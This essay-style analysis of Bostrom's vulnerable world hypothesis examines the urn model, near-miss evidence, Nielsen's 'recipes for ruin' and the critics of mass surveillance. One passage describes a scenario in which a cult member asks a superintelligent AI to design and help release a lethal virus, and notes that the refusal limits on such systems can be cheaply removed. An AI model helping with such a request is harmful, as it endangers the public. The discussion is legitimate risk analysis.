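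### Whether humanity has just been lucky

Bostrom claims that humanity has just been lucky so far. Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. Part of the difficulty is that "lucky" here can mean either that humanity has been careless without coming to harm or that it has narrowly escaped disaster. A person who crosses a field blindfolded has been careless whether or not the field contains mines, but has had a narrow escape only if it does. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that humanity has been careless, but they don't show that it has had a narrow escape.

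Survival alone is weak evidence that humanity narrowly escaped disaster. If each of 1,000 inventions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, the chance of surviving them all was 37 per cent. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it was 99 per cent. Survival therefore favors the safer urn by a factor of about 2.7. The claim that humanity narrowly escaped needs separate evidence that the danger existed.

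The record of nuclear near misses is evidence of this kind. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on such incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to war. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of war was always very low.

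People can disagree widely about near misses because a list of incidents does not show how close each one came to war. If each of ten serious incidents had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through them all was about 60 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, it was about 95 per cent. Near misses also show only how people handled a gray ball they had already drawn, not how close anyone came to drawing a black one.

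Bostrom remarks that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The laws of physics were the same before and after 1933, so nuclear weapons were never going to be easy to make. We were lucky only in the sense that scientists then had no way of knowing this. His remark supports the view that people began the research without knowing how dangerous it was, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how many black balls remain in the urn.

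### Judging the hypothesis by its usefulness

Bostrom could reply that most of these tests are irrelevant, since he says his main purpose is not to show that the VWH is true. His "chief contribution" is a set of concepts that help people notice important possibilities, and concepts should be judged by whether they are useful. A doctor's checklist can be valuable even if most patients have none of the diseases on it. The VWH does fairly well by this standard, because its distinction between weapons that tempt a few fanatics and weapons that tempt powerful states is useful whether or not either kind ever causes devastation.

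The urn model's concepts can be useful and still mislead people. One reader in the discussion of Bostrom's paper worried that the urn makes devastation look inevitable, which Bostrom does not claim, and could lead people to restrict science more than necessary. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often overstate what Bostrom says about mass surveillance, which he calls necessary only for certain kinds of black ball.

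Usefulness also cannot replace evidence when governments choose policies. Bostrom ties the strength of the case for surveillance to the probability of the VWH, so that case is fifty times as strong at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent. A government cannot determine which figure is right from a helpful set of concepts.

Researchers can make some progress by testing the claims on which particular vulnerabilities depend.

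| Claim | What researchers can measure | Result that would make such a vulnerability less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction is becoming easier | The money, time and skill needed to cause a given amount of harm | These requirements stay high for decades |
| Some people would use the means | How many people attempt mass killings, and why | Almost nobody who could do great harm tries to |
| Ordinary policing would fail | The share of serious plots that police discover | Police stop nearly all of them without mass surveillance |
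| Defenses arrive too late | The time between a new threat and a working defense | Exposure windows become very short |
| More investment favors attackers | Success rates as both sides spend more | Defenders gain the advantage at levels of spending they can afford |
| Connected systems are becoming fragile | The damage that shocks of a given size cause | The damage shrinks as systems grow |

Some of this evidence is indirect. Bostrom notes that hackers have already disabled city services to extort money, which shows that some people will do great damage for profit. But he thinks far fewer people would use nuclear weapons, so counting hackers would greatly overstate the danger. Ćirković proposes his map of possible technologies partly as a way to assess the vulnerable world hypothesis.

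Researchers can combine such measurements for a single field. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some line of research will make mass killing easy by 2050, a 90 per cent chance that somebody would then try it, and a 50 per cent chance that no defense would be ready. The chance of disaster from that source is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. If a new kind of vaccine cuts the chance of having no defense ready to 10 per cent, the total falls to 1.8 per cent. The estimate is only as accurate as the three figures, but researchers can revise each one without waiting for a disaster.

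## What remains of the hypothesis without the urn

A defender of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) can accept every objection to the urn and still keep the hypothesis. Bostrom's precise statement mentions neither chance nor independence. It refers to a set of capabilities, so inventions need not be separate items. It also specifies the kind of society that acquires them, so a technology need not be equally dangerous everywhere. On this view the urn is only a teaching aid, whose limitations Bostrom himself acknowledged, and showing that it misdescribes invention does not show that the danger is absent.

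Bostrom's own advice also conflicts with the literal urn. He recommends differential technological development, but concedes that this "doesn't really make sense" in the original model, where nobody can tell a dangerous ball from a protective one. He therefore modifies the model to fit the recommendation.

### Bostrom's amended urn

Bostrom changes every assumption of the simple urn model except the rule that no ball can go back. He gives the balls textures that hint at their color, which makes the draws less blind. He ties some balls together with strings and makes the urn tubular so that some must come out before others, so draws depend on one another. He also adds a throng of competing prospectors, whose hopes make some balls likelier to come out than others.

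The changes also affect one another. Textures protect people only if the prospectors pay attention to them, and prospectors competing for gold may grab a suspicious ball because it looks valuable. Bostrom thinks the culture of science makes this worse, and describes its ethos as the belief that "every ball must be extracted from the urn as quickly as possible" and shown to everyone.

When strings tie beneficial technologies to dangerous ones, avoiding the danger also means giving up the benefits. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He argues that nobody could have had the benefits without the danger.

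The amended urn describes invention much better than the literal one. But each amendment is easier to state directly, without the urn: people have some foresight, inventions depend on earlier ones, and researchers compete. The argument for the vulnerable world hypothesis can be stated just as directly.

### The argument in plain terms

Without the urn, the argument is as follows:

1. Technological development continues.
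2. Some set of capabilities would make devastation extremely likely in a world in the semi-anarchic default condition.
3. Continued development will reach that set.
4. The world will still be in the default condition when that happens.
5. Therefore, devastation will at some point be extremely likely.

The VWH itself consists of two of these claims, that a devastating set exists and that continued development will reach it. It is conditional on development continuing and the default condition persisting, and Bostrom predicts neither.

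If a fatal technology is possible but nobody ever finds it, Bostrom's informal version of the VWH is true, because the urn does contain a black ball. His precise version is false in that case, since nobody attains the capability. Combining the two claims by calling some "reachable" set of capabilities devastating would hide this difference, because "reachable" can mean that people could get there or that they will.

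Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a devastating set exists and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that continued development would reach it. The VWH then has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If there is also a 90 per cent chance that development continues and a 70 per cent chance that the default condition persists, the chance that the world ends up in the situation Bostrom fears is about 13 per cent. An objection lowers that figure only if it lowers at least one of these four probabilities.

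| Objection | Premise it touches | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Invention is not random | Development reaches the set | Strengthens it for technologies that many people seek |
| Earlier inventions shape later ones | Development reaches the set | May put some dangers out of reach and bring others within reach together |
| Societies can choose what to invent | Development reaches the set | Weakens it if restraint lasts, though lasting restraint may require leaving the default condition |
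| People can foresee some dangers | Development reaches the set | Weakens it for dangers that everyone able to create them agrees to avoid |
| Some inventions can be undone | A devastating set exists | Weakens it for technologies that need rare skills, but hardly at all for easy ones |
| Dangers bring countermeasures | A devastating set exists | Weakens it where defenses are in place soon enough |
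| Harm comes in degrees and depends on the society | None | Bostrom's definitions already specify a threshold and a kind of society |
| The hypothesis is hard to test | None | Limits how confident anybody can be that the premises are true or false |

The survival formula, (1 − p)^n, requires draws to be random and independent, but this argument does not. Disproving those assumptions therefore refutes only a way of calculating the risk. The argument still depends on people reaching the dangerous technology, which is harder to defend without an urn.

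### Whether people will reach every danger

People who keep drawing from a finite urn without replacement will eventually draw every ball. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out." The same would be true of real technologies only if people searched the whole space of possible inventions, or at least the part that contains the dangerous one.

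That space may be far too large to search fully. Nielsen thinks people will never discover most possible technologies, no matter how much intelligence or computing power they apply. For example, a protein chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. A laboratory that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about one in 10^94.

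Technological progress could even end while a fatal invention remains undiscovered. Bostrom defines "technological maturity" as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible, and a civilization could reach that level without making every possible invention.

People do not search at random, and this makes a danger much easier to find. Nielsen discusses "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He argues that our survival does not show that such a substance would be hard to make, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would try only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water well could work out which arrangements to try.

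Suppose that one design in a trillion has some dangerous property. A billion random tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. If scientific understanding makes each test 10,000 times as likely to succeed, the chance that all billion tests miss is about 1 in 22,000. Evidence that invention is not random therefore supports Bostrom's argument here, as long as somebody's research leads toward such designs. But researchers who understand a danger can also use that knowledge to avoid it.

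People may not recognize a catastrophic technology until they are very close to it. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires, but magnesium can burn in it. A little oxygen and a strong enough spark might start a fire that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and then the fire would be trivial to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the science, but the point does not depend on the details. The inhabitants would not need to search the whole space of technologies to find this dangerous one, because ordinary curiosity about chemistry would lead them to it.

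The argument therefore requires only that the region people will actually explore contains one devastating set of capabilities, not that people will eventually find everything. This is plausible for dangers close to something useful, such as a pathogen that researchers might create while studying vaccines, but much less plausible for an isolated danger that nobody has a reason to look for. Unlimited time does not make either discovery certain, although it would if people were drawing blindly from an urn.

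### Recipes for ruin

People expressed similar fears long before Bostrom proposed the urn. According to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguably gave an early version of the hypothesis in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Nielsen offers the fullest recent version of the hypothesis without an urn. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. This question is narrower than Bostrom's, though Nielsen treats the two as the same. It covers weapons that individuals could use, but not a technology that tempts powerful states to strike first or one that leads billions of people each to do a little damage. Nielsen's threshold is also much higher than Bostrom's, which is 15 per cent.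 A proof that there are no recipes for ruin would therefore leave much of the VWH intact.

Nielsen's main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. He thinks it could quickly uncover recipes that people might otherwise take centuries to find or never find. If so, the size of the region people explore depends on the tools they have.

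He tests the idea on a scenario in which a member of a doomsday cult asks an artificial superintelligence to design a lethal virus and help release it. One objection is that developers would train the system to refuse. He replies that other developers would build systems without such limits, and that people can remove the limits cheaply.

Another objection is that hardly anybody wants to end the world. Nielsen answers with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one by developing chemical and biological weapons. He cites a historian who says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. The case is strong evidence that an apocalyptic residual exists, but it also shows how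 far a group with money and trained scientists can fall short of its aims. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they lack.

Nielsen thinks the strongest reply is that societies will deal with dangers as they appear. With help from artificial superintelligence, governments could control the equipment for making viruses, companies could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and police could watch for plots. People handled the ozone hole and the spread of nuclear weapons this way, without predicting either long in advance. Nielsen accepts that this approach has usually worked and expects it to keep working in the short term. He doubts it will last, because it requires dangers to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and because nothing guarantees that defense will be as easy as attack.

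To illustrate a sudden change, he cites Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's error shows that a well-informed person can be completely wrong, but it is weaker evidence about institutions, since other parts of the same government had spent years building the bomb. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with a better example, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which surprised the bomb's own designers.

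### Objections to the hypothesis in any form

Some critics would reject the VWH even without the urn. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to something like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, a devastating set of capabilities is less likely to be within reach, however we model invention.

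The physicist David Deutsch's ideas pose a more fundamental challenge. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he rejects the view that people survive because the Earth is a kind environment. Most people would die in Oxfordshire, where he lives, without clothes, shelter and medicine, and knowledge makes it habitable. Applied to the VWH, this suggests that the world is always dangerous and that people stay alive by learning how to deal with its dangers. A society that slowed research for fear of a black ball would also slow the research that could protect it.

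This is a good reason to reject a general halt to research, which Bostrom also rejects, but it does not show that the VWH is false. A soluble problem can still kill people before they solve it, as infections did for thousands of years before antibiotics. Enough people survived infections to keep working on the problem, but a black ball might not leave enough survivors to do that.

Deutsch also criticizes Bayesianism, which Walker describes in *Against Bayesianism* as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. Walker introduces an interview with Deutsch by asking whether it makes sense to quantify beliefs about the future. If it does not, nobody can calculate how likely the VWH is. Bostrom then cannot argue for surveillance proportional to that probability, and his critics cannot call the hypothesis improbable. Both sides would have to argue from what is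 known about particular technologies.

One reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* draws on Deutsch to object that words such as "common" have no clear meaning for infinite sets. For example, there are as many whole numbers divisible by a trillion as there are whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with a trillion times itself. An infinite urn would therefore have no definite share of black balls. This is a problem for the survival formula, which needs such a share, but not for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because one devastating set of capabilities is enough and people will only ever make a finite number of inventions.

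### Targeted and general protection

A person who accepts the VWH still has to decide how to respond, and one option is to adopt safeguards in a particular field. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests background checks for workers in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials and equipment, and tighter rules on who can buy supplies. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

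Such measures can work well if a technology has a bottleneck. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a crude bomb could be very simple to build. Nobody is known to have built one this way, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to obtain.

General protection is supposed to work whatever the dangerous technology turns out to be. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Strong global governance would do a similar job for states.

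Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to begin with targeted measures, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and might not work for long. How serious these limits are depends on where the dangers lie. Suppose research is divided into 50 fields, and governments can closely guard three. They would cover 6 per cent of the danger if every field were equally likely to produce a black ball, but 80 per cent if they could identify three fields that account for that much of it.

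The urn model influences policy most in the choice between general and targeted protection. If invention is a blind draw, governments have no reason to guard against some technologies more than others, so protection has to be general. If people can partly recognize dangerous technologies in advance, governments can concentrate on the suspicious ones. Bostrom could answer that the unguarded 20 per cent is still too much if a single failure devastates civilization. He is right that only general measures can give a general ability to stop black balls, but this is nearly true by definition and does not show that the extra protection justifies universal surveillance.

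### Lead time and the slowness of agreement

Bostrom argues that if governments wait to build a surveillance system until they see a specific danger, it might be too late. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

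If the system takes ten years to build and the danger becomes clear two years before people can use the technology, civilization is exposed for eight years. At a constant rate of 0.05 catastrophes a year, the risk of at least one in that time is about 33 per cent. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments might build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

International agreement may be even slower. States need time to understand a proposal, object to it, negotiate the details and set up institutions, and one government may change its mind while others are still deciding. Suppose a treaty needs 20 states, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to sign in any given year. All 20 are willing at once in only about 12 per cent of years, so the average wait is about eight years. If the chance is 80 per cent, the average wait is almost 90 years.

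Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main historical evidence. Both superpowers knew that a war could destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Lewis-Jones also argues that the liberal international order has not addressed the existential threat of nuclear war. Bostrom acknowledges the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample, because under it governments successfully dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies could replace those chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas a state that gives up nuclear weapons may fear for its survival. Agreement is therefore likely to be slowest for weapons that offer a decisive advantage.

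A weakness in the argument from lead time is its assumption that only a warning about a specific weapon is useful. Governments may have only days between learning of a recipe and seeing someone use it, but they may have known for decades that the field was dangerous. In Bostrom's example, the fatal result comes from a biology laboratory, the kind of place he wants to monitor more closely. A review before publication might have stopped the paper without requiring anyone to wear a freedom tag. General surveillance has a clear advantage only if the danger comes from a field that nobody suspected, or if the targeted measures fail.

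### What critics say about the remedy

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered disease, and a government that could watch everybody might not use that power to protect them. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a technology is not a black ball if vaccines would stop it in time. But this reply doesn't help governments decide today whether to spend money on vaccines or cameras, because they don't know whether vaccines would work in time. Tabarrok's point about misuse applies in either case.

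In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating humanity's survival as a security problem at all. They are responding to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who proposed a security policy for humanity as a whole. They note that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain. If governments treat risks as threats, they can justify emergency powers against anything that might make harm possible later, and such an emergency may never end. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what humanity's interests are, and fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name. They consider the VWH the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritical thinking about security can lead.

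This is an objection to what Bostrom infers from the VWH. It doesn't dispute any premise of the argument, including that a devastating technology could exist. Bostrom can answer part of it, since he claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. He also limits these powers to stopping acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes and preventing failures of cooperation that would devastate civilization. But he adds that, as far as the VWH is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the solution on everybody else by methods that are not fully legitimate, which is very close to the outcome Hobson and Corry fear.

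Bostrom himself calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it, and revealing only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more reckless one begun in a crisis. But it could equally encourage reckless projects, and he admits that even a well-run system might inspire others to build systems without the same safeguards.

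Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He means a combination of proofs where they apply and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, as he thinks a mathematical proof of the whole system is impossible. He finds it encouraging that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves many obvious improvements to try. He has not yet offered a design, and the hardest part would be making guarantees that hold even when a frightened government wants to remove them.
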